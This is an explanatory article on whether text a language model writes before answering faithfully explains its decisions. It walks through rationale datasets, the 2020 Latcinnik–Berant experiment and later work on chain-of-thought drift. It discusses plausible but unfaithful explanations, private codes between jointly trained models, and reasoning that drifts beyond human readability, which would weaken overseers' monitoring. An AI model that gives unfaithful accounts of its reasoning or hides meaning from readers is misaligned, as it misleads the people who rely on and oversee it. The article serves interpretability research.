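# Intermediate text as an explanation of a language model's decisions: benefits and limits

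## What it means to explain a decision by text written before it

A language model can write text between reading an input and giving its answer, and people who see both often take the text as the reason for the answer. Suppose a shop uses a model to label customer messages as "complaint" or "praise". One message reads: "Order 4417. This is my third kettle from you and it leaks as well. Wonderful." The model first writes "The customer has received another faulty kettle and is being sarcastic", then outputs the label "complaint". A clerk who reads both will probably conclude that the model chose the label because of the fault and the sarcasm. That may be true. But if order numbers hardly ever appeared outside complaints in the model's training data, "4417" may have been enough for the model to choose "complaint", whatever sentence it wrote first.

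In such a system, the classifier is the part that picks one answer from a fixed set, here the two labels, and the generator is the part that writes the sentence. One model can do both jobs. The sentence is intermediate text, which is natural-language text that a model writes after reading the input and before giving its answer. "Rationale" is a broader term for any free text offered as the reason for an answer, whether the model wrote it before the answer or after. An end-to-end model goes from message to label without writing anything in between, which leaves an outsider little to inspect. Latcinnik and Berant (2020) gave this as their motive for adding text in *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation*. There is good reason for this worry. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) cite a classifier that distinguished documents about Christianity from documents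 about atheism with 94% accuracy. Inspection showed that it relied on words in the document headers, such as "Posting" and "Host".

### Three orders of work

Text and answer can come in three orders:

    explain then predict:   message → sentence → label
    predict then explain:   message → label → sentence
    both in one output:     message → label + sentence

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, tested explanations written before and after the answer on the same multiple-choice questions. In the first setup, a language model read the question and choices and wrote an explanation, which they called "reasoning", and a separate classifier then read all three and picked an answer. In the second, the language model received the question and the answer and wrote a justification, which they called "rationalization".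 A rationalization may describe how the answer was chosen, but it cannot have influenced the choice because it was written afterward. The reasoning text seemed to help the classifier, which answered 72.6% of the development questions correctly with it, against 63.8% for the same kind of classifier without explanations.

In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used the single-output design, training one model to write a label and its explanation as one string. For a film review whose author found the acting terrible, the target was "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Because the label comes first, the model writes "negative" before any of the explanation. Narang and colleagues acknowledged that the model might make up a reasonable-sounding explanation that was not the real cause of its decision.

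Even when a system writes the text first, it may already have made the decision. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) repeats the objection that, in explain-then-predict systems, the generator has to lean towards a label before it can write a case for it. In the kettle example, "is being sarcastic" already amounts to "complaint", so the generator may have made the choice internally, where nobody can see it, and the classifier may only have read it off the text.

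The order of label and explanation still has measurable effects. Camburu and colleagues compared designs on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Their label-first model got 83.96% of labels right. Two explanation-first models, whose classifier saw only the explanation, got 81.59% and 81.71% right but wrote better explanations. The researchers graded explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand and judged about 35% of the label-first model's correct (counting only pairs it had labelled correctly), against 50% and 64% for the explanation-first models. The comparison is not quite even, because they selected the label-first model for its labels and the other two for their text.

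A chain of thought is step-by-step text that a model writes before giving its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters if the model writes these steps before or after the answer. On a set of mathematical word problems, writing the steps first greatly raised accuracy. When the model answered first and wrote the steps afterwards, it scored about as well as a model that wrote no steps.

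### The path around the text

Let x stand for the input, z for the intermediate text and y for the answer. The clerk's natural reading is a single chain, x → z → y. In many systems, though, the classifier sees x as well as z, and this opens a second path:

    x → z → y     through the text
    x ─────→ y     around the text

The same thing in probabilities:

    p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

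The generator supplies p(z | x), the probability of each possible text given the input. The classifier supplies p(y | x, z), the probability of each answer given both the input and the text. The sum runs over every text the generator might write. If p(y | x, z) is the same for every z, then z drops out and the system is an end-to-end model whose text has no effect on its answer. Replacing p(y | x, z) with p(y | z) closes the second path, because the classifier then sees only the text. Researchers call this design a bottleneck, and it has its own drawbacks.

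The second path is a practical problem as well as a formal one. Latcinnik and Berant, who trained a generator and a classifier together, warned that a classifier with enough knowledge of its own could answer the question directly and ignore the text. The path also remains open with a chain of thought, because the model can still use the question when it writes the answer. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) of research on the inner workings of multi-step reasoning, describes work by Dutta and colleagues that found both paths in one model. The model computed an answer straight from the question while it also followed the written steps, and the two computations converged in its later layers. The text may therefore change the answer for some inputs and make no difference for others.

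### Faithful, plausible, readable

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. Readability, or how easily a person can follow the text, is separate from both.

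The kettle sentence could be plausible but unfaithful. If deleting "Order 4417" from the message flips the label to "praise", then the label depended on the order number, and the remark about sarcasm gives the wrong cause. A model might instead write "3rd, 又 leak, wonderful≠good" (又 is Chinese for "again"). If the classifier relies only on the repeated leak and the inverted "wonderful", this line is faithful, but the clerk would struggle to understand it.

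Text like that second line is plausible. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model the company trained with rewards for correct final answers and for following a set format, but with no constraint on the content of its reasoning. Its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, but that doesn't show whether they were faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that plausible but unfaithful text may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached that prediction. Reading more carefully would not tell the judge whether the explanation is faithful, because human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility, and anyone who understood the model well enough to check faithfulness would not need the explanation.

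Showing that people make better decisions with explanations than without them also does not prove that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words in the input when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would come to trust the answers with the nicer-looking marks and make better decisions, even though the marks have nothing to do with how the system arrived at its answers.

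They also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable, because any explanation approximates what the model did and loses information. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or region of inputs. The shop can then ask which kinds of message the clerk can rely on the sentence for, which is more manageable than a yes-or-no question.

### Free text and highlighted words

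Another common kind of explanation marks words in the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) call these highlights in their review of explanation datasets, *Teach Me to Explain*, and describe free text as more expressive and generally more readable. One of their examples pairs a sentence about a race dog running on a track with the claim that the dog is running around its yard. The correct label is "contradiction". Highlights could mark "track" and "yard", but the reason for the label is a fact that neither sentence states, which a person supplied in free text: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

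Pictures raise the same difficulty. *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one diner points at another to tell the waitress who ordered the pancakes. He points because she is bringing the food and does not know whose order is whose, but no region of the photograph shows that she doesn't know this.

Free text is prone to hallucination because nothing ties it to the input, as Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) point out in *FRAME*. It can be wrong about the world, which a reader may notice. It can also be wrong about the model, which is harder to notice. For example, a customer may really be sarcastic even though the sarcasm played no part in the label. Highlights can be wrong about the model too, but a tester can roughly check them by erasing the marked words and seeing whether the decision changes.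 The remark about race tracks corresponds to no words in the input that a tester could erase, so the tester has to alter or remove the explanation itself, and that only works if the classifier reads it.

### From human explanations to reasoning models

Much of the early work relied on explanations that people had written. For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues paid more than 6,000 online workers to explain the labels of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The workers highlighted the words that mattered, then wrote a justification. When the researchers graded 1,000 of these, they found an error rate of just under 10%. CoS-E, which Rajani and colleagues built in 2019, does the same for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with 8,560 questions in its first version. Asked what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do (the answer is "have fun"), one worker wrote "Usually a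 hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The collection is noisy; for example, Narang and colleagues found "american horror comedy film directed" as the explanation for an answer about cooties. In addition, 58% of the explanations contain the correct answer, which risks label leakage, meaning text that gives away the answer without giving a reason for it. A more basic limit of both datasets is that the workers saw the correct answer before they wrote, so their explanations are reasons why that answer is right. A model trained to imitate them learns to write plausible text, but, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, this kind of training does not guarantee that the text is faithful.

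In 2020 Latcinnik and Berant dropped the human explanations and trained their generator only on whether its text led to the right answer. Later work used intermediate text mainly to improve performance. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, mentions the "scratchpads" on which Nye and colleagues had models write out intermediate computations. Wei and colleagues then showed that a very large model needs no extra training for this. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, and the accuracy of the largest models on a set of mathematical word problems more than doubled, while small models gained nothing. They described the chain of thought as a window into the model, "suggesting how it might have arrived at a particular answer", and left a full account of the model's computation as an open question. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, which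 is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI argued that such text could help people monitor the model, provided it is "faithful and legible", a condition that researchers have disputed since. OpenAI also chose to show o1 users a model-written summary instead of the raw chain of thought.

Three conditions bear on whether any system's text explains its decisions: people can read the text, the decision depends on it, and it doesn't leave out causes. Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee meeting the others. The sentence about the kettle is readable even if the classifier never uses it. If the classifier does use it, so that deleting the sentence changes the label, the order number may still have caused the generator to write about a complaint, and the clerk cannot learn this from the sentence.

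## A generator and a classifier trained together: the 2020 experiment

Latcinnik and Berant wanted intermediate text that people could read and that the decision would depend on, without paying anyone to write explanations. Their system answers multiple-choice questions in two steps. A generator reads the question and writes a few words, which they call the hypothesis, and a classifier then uses those words to choose among the candidate answers. For the question "what would use a musical instrument?", whose correct answer was "orchestra", one version of the generator wrote "band concert orchestra music show".

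Unlike the language model of Rajani and colleagues, the generator isn't given the candidate answers, so it can't simply produce text to support one of them. Latcinnik and Berant wanted to find out what knowledge the model used, rather than to raise accuracy. They assumed that end-to-end training was already a good way to get answers out of a language model.

They believed they were the first to use a layer of text in this way to explain a question-answering model, which is true only in a narrow sense. Camburu and colleagues and Rajani and colleagues had already built systems that generated an explanation before making a prediction, though they trained the generators on human explanations. Even earlier, *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) trained a generator and a predictor together without marked rationales, but its generator could only select words from the input. The 2020 experiment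 was new in combining a generator that could write any words with training supervised only by the right answers.

Most of the experiments used *CommonsenseQA*, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. To build it, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) took several concepts that have the same relation to one source concept in ConceptNet, a public graph of general knowledge. Crowd workers then wrote questions that mention the source concept and fit only one of the others, which makes loose association a poor guide to the answer. Latcinnik and Berant used 12,102 of these questions, each with five candidate answers, so guessing would get 20% right. Their generator and classifier were both XLNet, a language model from 2019. Models have improved a great deal since then. *General Decision Models* (2026) gives an accuracy of 91% for one recent model on a sample of 200 CommonsenseQA questions,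 so the 2020 scores of around 70% are now useful only for comparing one design with another.

### Learning from the right answer alone

In training, the generator produces a hypothesis, the classifier gives some probability to the right answer, and an optimizer adjusts both parts to raise that probability. With x for the question, z for the hypothesis and y* for the right answer, training maximizes

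    E over z ~ p(z | x) of [ log p(y* | x, z) ]

which is the average log-probability of the right answer over all the hypotheses the generator might write. There are far too many of these to compute the average exactly, so a sampled hypothesis stands in for it. Latcinnik and Berant call this weak supervision, because the generator gets one signal for the whole hypothesis and no target for any single word.

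The same objective has come back in work on chains of thought. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, use it to train models on problems such as proofs, whose long answers are hard to mark automatically. They show that it is a lower bound on the log-probability that the whole system gives to the right answer:

    log Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y* | x, z)  ≥  Σ_z p(z | x) · log p(y* | x, z)

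The two sides are equal if every text the model might write gives the right answer the same probability, as happens when the classifier ignores the text. The objective therefore doesn't reward the classifier for using the text as such, and where the question is enough to find the answer, training can end with text that has no effect on the answer.

A more basic obstacle is that the generator outputs separate words. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how a slight change in each parameter would change the loss (the measure of error), then adjusts the parameters to lower it. This requires every step between parameter and loss to be smooth, and choosing a word is not. If the probability of "pool" rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the generator will usually choose the same word and the loss won't change. Occasionally the word will switch and the loss will jump. Neither case gives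 a usable slope, so backpropagation can train the classifier but not the generator.

Latcinnik and Berant got round this with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. It rests on a way of drawing a random word: take the log-probability of each word, add a random number from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and pick the word with the highest total. Over many draws, each word comes up exactly as often as its probability requires. The estimator then sets a smooth function, the softmax, beside this hard choice:

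    y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j) / τ)

Here π_i is the probability of word i, g_i is its random number, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and τ is 1:

            log-probability    noise     total    softmax
    bath        −0.69          +0.10     −0.59     0.36
    pool        −1.20          +1.00     −0.20     0.54
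    sink        −1.61          −0.30     −1.91     0.10

"Pool" has the highest total, so the classifier receives only that word. But when the learning signal travels back, the algorithm behaves as though the classifier had received the blend 0.36, 0.54, 0.10, which changes smoothly with the generator's parameters. If slightly more weight on "bath" would have made the right answer more likely, the generator moves towards "bath", even though it wrote "pool" this time. A lower temperature brings the blend closer to a single word (at τ = 0.5 it is 0.31, 0.67, 0.02), but Jang and colleagues point out that it also makes the gradients noisier.

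However, the slope belongs to a slightly different computation from the one that produced the answer. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, describe estimators of this family as biased but low in variance, and computationally efficient because they need only one pass through the loss function. The main alternative, REINFORCE, samples whole texts and makes the ones that led to good answers more likely. Its estimates don't have this bias, but they vary a lot from sample to sample. Newer straight-through methods such as ReinMax reduce the bias but add some variance, which Wang and Bui try to reduce. Tang and colleagues use REINFORCE-type gradients for their chains of thought and reduce the variance by comparing each sampled text with the others for the same question.

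Latcinnik and Berant first tried their method on a toy task. They made 7,625 questions of the form "What is a dog?", each with the same six possible answers (plant, bird, fish, mammal, reptile and bacteria). GPT-2, another 2019 language model, wrote a single word, and a very simple classifier compared that word with the category names. This method got 84.0% right, against 86.5% for an end-to-end model. Removing the straight-through step lowered accuracy to 61.0%, while removing only the Gumbel noise gave 84.7%. On this task, then, the noise hardly mattered, but the hard choice of a word during training mattered a great deal, because the classifier gets real words at test time and works poorly on them if it has trained on blends.

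### A classifier that never sees the question

Passing gradients to the generator doesn't make the classifier use the generator's words. A classifier that is a second copy of XLNet contains as much knowledge as the generator, so it can classify without them. Even with a weaker classifier, training could produce a private code between the two models. If the generator wrote "giraffe" whenever the answer was a piece of furniture, the classifier could learn the code and score well, but a human reader wouldn't understand the decision any better.

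Latcinnik and Berant's remedy was a classifier too simple to do either of these things easily. Language models represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The similarity classifier has no parameters except these word vectors, and it does not receive the question. It scores each candidate by taking the dot product of every hypothesis word with every word in the candidate, then averaging:

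    s_i = (1 / (|c| · |a_i|)) · Σ_j Σ_k  c_j · a_ik

Here c_j is the vector of the j-th hypothesis word, a_ik is the vector of the k-th word of candidate i, and |c| and |a_i| are the numbers of words in the hypothesis and in candidate i. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In an invented example, each word's vector has two numbers. The hypothesis is "bath water", where "bath" is (2, 0) and "water" is (1, 1). The candidates are "tub", which is (1, 0), and "lake", which is (0, 1). The dot products with "tub" are 2 and 1, which average 1.5. The dot products with "lake" are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The softmax of these averages gives "tub" and "lake" probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27.

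| | "tub" | "lake" |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of "bath" | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Contribution of "water" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Because the score is a sum, anyone can see exactly what each word contributed. Few explanations of a neural network's decision are this exact. "Water" adds the same amount to both candidates, so the preference for "tub" comes entirely from "bath". Replacing the vector for "water" with zeros would leave the probabilities at 0.73 and 0.27.

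However, the exactness covers only the step from words to answer and doesn't explain why the generator wrote "bath". It also applies to vectors, whereas the reader sees words. Latcinnik and Berant concede that words are not guaranteed to keep their meaning as training changes the vectors, so the contribution of "bath" could be exactly correct and still mislead someone who takes the word in its usual sense.

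The formula also explains much about the generated text. Averaging discards word order, so grammar cannot improve a score. It also favours repetition. If the generator writes "bath bath" instead of "bath water", the scores become 2 and 0, and the probability of "tub" rises from 0.73 to 0.88. The generator did learn to repeat words. When Latcinnik and Berant had it write three words in a row and trained it with only the similarity classifier, 63% of the words were repetitions, and it answered the question of where to store an unused chess set with "cupboard cupboard cupboard".

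### Training both classifiers at once

A classifier that only compares words gives up a lot of accuracy. Latcinnik and Berant therefore trained it alongside a full XLNet classifier, which reads the question, the candidate and the hypothesis. Both receive the same hypothesis and share the same word vectors, and training maximizes the sum of their log-probabilities for the right answer:

    E over z ~ p(z | x) of [ log p_sim(y* | z) + log p_LM(y* | x, z) ]

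The similarity classifier trains with the generator first, as a warm-up, and the XLNet classifier joins later. The two classifiers' losses are then added together. Suppose the XLNet classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 from the question alone, while the hypothesis is useless and the similarity classifier can only guess, giving the right answer 0.2. The losses (negative logarithms) are about 0.11 and 1.61. Nearly all the loss comes from the similarity classifier, so training reduces the total mainly by improving the generator's hypotheses. The summed loss doesn't force the XLNet classifier to use those hypotheses, but it does train the generator to make them useful.

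A similar problem and remedy have appeared in the training of reasoning models. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small language model only for correct answers on 40 tasks. On 19 of them, the model's answers came to depend less on its written reasoning. An extra reward helped without reducing accuracy. The model earned it when a separate verifier reached the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together.

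Latcinnik and Berant made three further changes to keep the text meaningful. One was a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language. At each word, they compared the generator's probabilities with those of the original language model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

    D(p_gen ‖ p_NL) = Σ_w p_gen(w) · log( p_gen(w) / p_NL(w) )

This is zero when the two agree on every word w and grows as the generator favours words that were unlikely under the original model, so it discourages private codes. Another penalty discouraged repetition by adding −log(1 − p) to the loss for every word already in the hypothesis, where p is the probability of writing that word again. The added loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.1, and 2.3 when p is 0.9.

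The change that helped accuracy most was letting the generator pass on more information. One sampled word conveys little about the generator's other likely words, so in the top-K version the generator takes a single step and passes on its K most probable words together. For the question of what a human should use to submerge himself in water, the top-five generator gave "bath bathtub tub sink shower". These words are all different vocabulary entries, though entries can differ only in capitalization ("store" and "Store" count as two). The five words were unlikely to form a phrase because they are alternatives for the same position.

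### What the text cost in accuracy

The end-to-end XLNet model answered 71.0% of the CommonsenseQA development questions correctly. The best system with only the similarity classifier, which used the top three words, got 58.0%. Part of that gap arises because the end-to-end model lets every word of the question interact with every word of a candidate answer, and the similarity classifier does not. So Latcinnik and Berant built another comparison model, which encodes the question as a single vector and scores the candidates by dot product, with no text in between. It got 63.7%. By this estimate, about seven of the thirteen lost points come from the restricted interaction, and the other six or so come from passing on words instead of a vector and from the difficulty of training through the words.

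Adding penalties to tidy the text lowered accuracy. The generator that wrote three words in sequence scored 54.0% without penalties, 51.3% with the KL penalty, and 49.0% with both penalties, while repetitions fell from 63% to 19%. Latcinnik and Berant were surprised that the KL penalty did not make the phrases more coherent.

Joint training recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. The best joint model, with the top five words, reached 70.9%, 0.1 points below the end-to-end model. On QASC, a set of science questions with eight candidates each, it scored 39.2% without further training, and the end-to-end model scored 38.9%. On the separate CommonsenseQA test questions, it scored only 63.5%. A drop from development to test scores seems to be usual for this benchmark. Rajani and colleagues saw one with their own models, and the organizers confirmed the trend.

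### Removing the text

A joint model could match the end-to-end model by ignoring the hypothesis and using only the question. To check for this, Latcinnik and Berant replaced the hypothesis with zeros when testing the trained models, but left the question in place.

| Training | Accuracy with text (%) | Accuracy with zeros (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet classifier, no similarity classifier | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
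| Joint, one word | 69.0 | 62.0 | −7.0 |
| Joint, three words in sequence | 69.0 | 63.5 | −5.5 |
| Joint, three words, both penalties | 70.0 | 65.0 | −5.0 |
| Joint, top three words | 70.0 | 60.4 | −9.6 |
| Joint, top five words | 70.9 | 60.7 | −10.2 |

Without the similarity classifier, removing the text changed nothing. That model also wrote meaningless hypotheses, so anyone who took its text as the reason for its answers would have been entirely wrong, and its accuracy of 70.0% would have given no warning. The best joint model lost 10.2 points. (The paper prints this as a drop of 13.1%, but 10.2 out of 70.9 is 14.4%.)

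The generated text could help or harm the model's answers. Asked "what are you using if there are speakers strapped on your ears?", the joint model with the top three words wrote the hypothesis "radio headphones music" and chose "headphones". Without the hypothesis, it chose "conference". For a question about where an aristocratic fox hunter might live, the hypothesis was "England France London" and the model chose "england". Without it, the model chose "new hampshire", which the dataset counts as correct. Such gains and losses offset each other in the totals, so the net change in accuracy can understate how often the text matters. If removing the text spoiled 15 answers in a hundred and repaired 5, accuracy would fall by only 10 points although 20 decisions had changed.

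On the other hand, the figure may overstate how much the meaning of the words matters. The XLNet classifier always received a hypothesis in training, so it may do badly on a row of zeros partly because the input is unfamiliar. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a model's response to an input unlike its training data depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting values. They removed random words from the inputs of text classifiers in several ways. On a sentiment task, replacing words with zero vectors left accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than replacing the same words with a standard mask token. Their models and task were different, but this gap is about as large as the whole drop in the 2020 experiment.

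The model without a similarity classifier stayed at 70.0% when given zeros because it had learned to ignore the hypothesis position, so its result does not resolve this worry. A fairer test would include some blank hypotheses in training. When Hase and colleagues included incomplete inputs in their classifiers' training, accuracy on such inputs improved by up to 22.9 points, and accuracy on normal inputs fell by 0.7 points on average. Later researchers have tested dependence on the text in other ways, such as cutting it short.

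The 2020 test shows that the joint classifier's answers depend on what it receives as the hypothesis. But the classifier could also answer most questions without the text. With zeros in its place, the best joint model still got 60.7% right, three times the rate of guessing. Latcinnik and Berant accordingly made a stronger claim for the similarity classifier than for the XLNet classifier. They regarded the similarity classifier's hypotheses as a strong influence on its decisions, because it has no other basis for making them. The XLNet classifier could ignore the text, and the removal test was their only evidence that it didn't.

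### Lists that raters preferred to sentences

For comparison, Latcinnik and Berant trained another generator in the conventional way, to predict the correct answer word by word, so it did not learn to give reasons. They then trained an XLNet classifier separately on its output, because training the two together worked poorly. This system got 66.7% of the development questions right, about four points less than the best joint model, but its text was more natural. For a question about what people do when they don't understand something, it generated "ask questions", while the top-five generator had produced "questions confusion confused puzzled confuse".

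They describe this as a trade-off in which training on whether the classifier answers correctly gives higher accuracy but "list-like" text, while training the generator to write the answer gives more natural text but lower accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues found a compatible result on the human explanations of CoS-E. Explanations from a model that also learned to output the label pointed to the right answer 62.0% of the time, compared with 53.5% for a model that learned only to explain.

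It is less clear how much of the list-like style comes from the training signal. The top-K method produces a list by design, and a similarity classifier that ignores word order does not reward the generator for writing anything else. But the joint models that wrote their three words in sequence also produced lists, such as "concert movies opera", and their XLNet classifier can take word order into account. The reader has to work out how the words in such a list relate to the answer.

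Some of the conventionally trained generator's output was not very natural either. With a limit of 30 word pieces, it produced "obsess, and obsess over." for the question about not understanding something, and "shelf unit drawer, and wall shelf (cabinet drawer)." for one about picture frames. It may have produced such wordy text at this limit because the correct answers it was trained on are mostly a word or two long.

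Latcinnik and Berant then asked six graduate students to rate hypotheses that four of their models had generated for 50 randomly chosen development questions. They shuffled the hypotheses, and three students rated each one as reasonable (1 point), somewhat reasonable (0.5) or not reasonable (0). The top-five lists scored 0.74 and the three-word lists with both penalties scored 0.72. The conventionally trained generator scored 0.60 with three word pieces. It had the lowest score, 0.55, with up to 30 word pieces, when its text was the longest and most like sentences.

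This may be partly because five loosely related words have five chances of including one that fits. The students were also rating plausibility, not faithfulness or readability. The order was different again on the removal test. Removing the 30-piece text, which the students found least reasonable, had the largest effect, lowering the classifier's accuracy from 66.7% to 48.4%. Thirty blank positions may disrupt a classifier more than five, but the result does show that a classifier can depend heavily on text that people find poor.

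### Using the hypotheses to find errors

Latcinnik and Berant also used the hypotheses to look for the causes of right and wrong answers. For the joint model with the top five words, they sorted the development questions by which of its two classifiers had answered correctly. They themselves then rated samples of the hypotheses on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Correct classifiers | Share of questions | Hypotheses rated | Average rating |
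|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49% | 100 | 0.94 |
| XLNet classifier only | 22% | 50 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 23% | 51 | 0.21 |

The 0.94 doesn't justify their confidence that the model does not "cheat" when both classifiers are right. The similarity classifier can only be right if the hypothesis is closer to the correct answer than to the other candidates, so choosing the questions it got right largely selects for good hypotheses. The rating also doesn't show whether the XLNet classifier used the words in the hypotheses on those questions.

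The exceptions among these correct answers are more informative. One question asks what a hostess who was good at her job always did with a smile. The generator wrote "dinner eat serve food meals", which suggests that it did not distinguish a hostess from a waitress. The model still chose "welcome guests" because the other candidates were weak. An end-to-end model would have given the same correct answer without showing the confusion.

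On questions that only the XLNet classifier answered correctly, about two-thirds of the similarity classifier's errors happened because the generator was not given the candidate answers. For "where would you find a monkey in the wild?" the generator wrote "wild woods bush range forest", which is a good reply, but the candidates were Thailand, captivity, a barrel, a research laboratory and a zoo.

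When both classifiers were wrong, Latcinnik and Berant found two main causes that together accounted for 54% of the unreasonable hypotheses. Sometimes the generator seemed to lack a specific fact. Asked which mall store sells jeans for a decent price, with GAP among the candidates, it wrote "store mall stores retail shop". It seemed to have the same weakness on QASC questions about specialized science. Asked "what traps particles?", where the expected answer was "flagellum or tiny hairs", it wrote "vacuum magnet particle cage trap".

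In other cases the generator ignored part of the question. For "Where would you use a folding chair but not store one?" it produced "cupboard cabinet closet drawer room", a list of places to store a chair. This gives a developer a useful lead, because it suggests a problem with handling "not" rather than a lack of knowledge about chairs. But the XLNet classifier also received the full question, including the "not", and could have gone wrong even without the hypothesis. As a first check, the developer could run the question again without the hypothesis.

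## How training shapes the wording, and what a list leaves out

Suppose the shop trains its generator and classifier only on whether the label comes out right. For the message about the third leaking kettle, the generator might write any of these:

    The customer has received another faulty kettle and is being sarcastic.
    faulty again sarcastic
    giraffe giraffe

If the classifier gives "complaint" a probability of 0.95 after each of the three texts, they all earn the same reward. Grammar, connectives and the usual meanings of words affect the reward only to the extent that they raise that probability. A classifier with long training on ordinary English may do slightly better with the full sentence, which would then earn a higher reward. But a classifier that trains alongside the generator can learn to associate "giraffe" with complaints. The same holds for reasoning models trained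 on outcomes because, as Yu and colleagues point out, the reward depends only on the final answer.

During this kind of training, a model's language can drift away from the way people use it, so that words shift from their usual meaning or the grammar becomes non-standard. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example from a small model working on a problem about the price of grooming a dog. The model wrote about the cost of the dog, which the problem never mentions, instead of the cost of the grooming. Every word is ordinary English, so a reader could easily miss the change. The paper also gives an example of the style that users of Anthropic's Claude models call "Claudish": "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge.

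### Why function words disappear

An experiment with summaries helps separate the causes of list-like text. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues trained a small language model, the speaker, to summarize passages for another model, the listener. The listener used only the summary to answer a question about the passage, and the speaker's reward was the overlap between that answer and the correct one.

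The listener stayed fixed while the speaker trained. When both models learn together, the meanings of their words are likely to drift from ordinary usage. A fixed listener largely prevents this, although a speaker can still learn to exploit the listener's quirks. Latcinnik and Berant's system had less protection against this drift because its generator and classifiers learned together.

With no limit on length, the summaries grew from about half as long as the passage to more than 70% of its length. Stöpler and colleagues therefore also tried charging the speaker for length:

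    score = (1 − λ) · (answer overlap) − λ · (summary length / passage length)

In an invented example, the passage has 50 words and λ is 0.5. The summary "The customer wants a refund because the parcel arrived two weeks late" has 12 words and scores 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38 if the listener answers perfectly. "Customer refund parcel two weeks late" has six words and scores 0.45 − 0.06 = 0.39 even if the answer overlap falls to 0.9. The training therefore favours the shorter text, although it makes the answers slightly worse.

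The heavier the penalty on length, the more telegraphic the speaker's summaries became, with fewer function words such as "the" and "because". Such words did little for the listener's performance, which had dropped only slightly when all the very common words were removed from the original passages. Stöpler and colleagues also tried a penalty on surprisal, which measures how improbable the text is according to the listener. Leaving out "the" reduces this penalty much less than it reduces the length penalty, because a string of content words alone is improbable. The telegraphic effect was far weaker with the surprisal penalty. None of the penalties improved the speaker's grammar beyond its starting level.

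This suggests that a reward for right answers allows lists but does not produce them by itself, and that a limit on length gives lists an advantage. In most versions of the 2020 experiment, the generator had room for only three or five words, so a "the" would have taken the place of a word like "headphones".

### How far the language can drift

Sullivan and Koller give a mathematical account of what such a reward permits. They measure language drift as the distance between how people would continue a prompt x and how the model does, where the continuation consists of a text z and an answer y:

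    drift = E over x of [ D( P_human(z, y | x) ‖ P_model(z, y | x) ) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which was also the penalty in the 2020 experiment, but here the human distribution comes first. The drift is therefore large when the model rarely writes something that people often write.

They prove that training on the correctness of answers sets no upper limit on this drift. Informally, one could replace every word in the model's intermediate text according to a fixed code and change how the model reads its own text to match. The answers and the reward would stay the same, but no person could follow the text. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of written examples does set a limit, because a model that drifted too far would stop predicting the examples well. However, if the examples are unreadable, the model will learn to write unreadable text.

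Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that readable reasoning may have to be given up for performance. The proof doesn't quite support this. Their measure covers the answer as well as the text, and it divides into two parts:

    drift = (drift in the text) + (drift in the answer that follows the text)

Suppose people reason well about a question but get the last step wrong 10% of the time. A model that writes exactly the same reasoning but gets the last step wrong 1% of the time has a drift of about 0.14. If it gets that step wrong once in a million times, its drift is about 1.06, and if it never does, its drift is infinite. The reasoning is equally readable in all three cases. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can lie entirely in the answers, but argue that on problems people usually get wrong, a model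 that wrote the usual human reasoning and then gave the right answer would have to be reading that reasoning in an unusual way. That is a good reply for such problems, but it doesn't show that right answers and readable text conflict in general.

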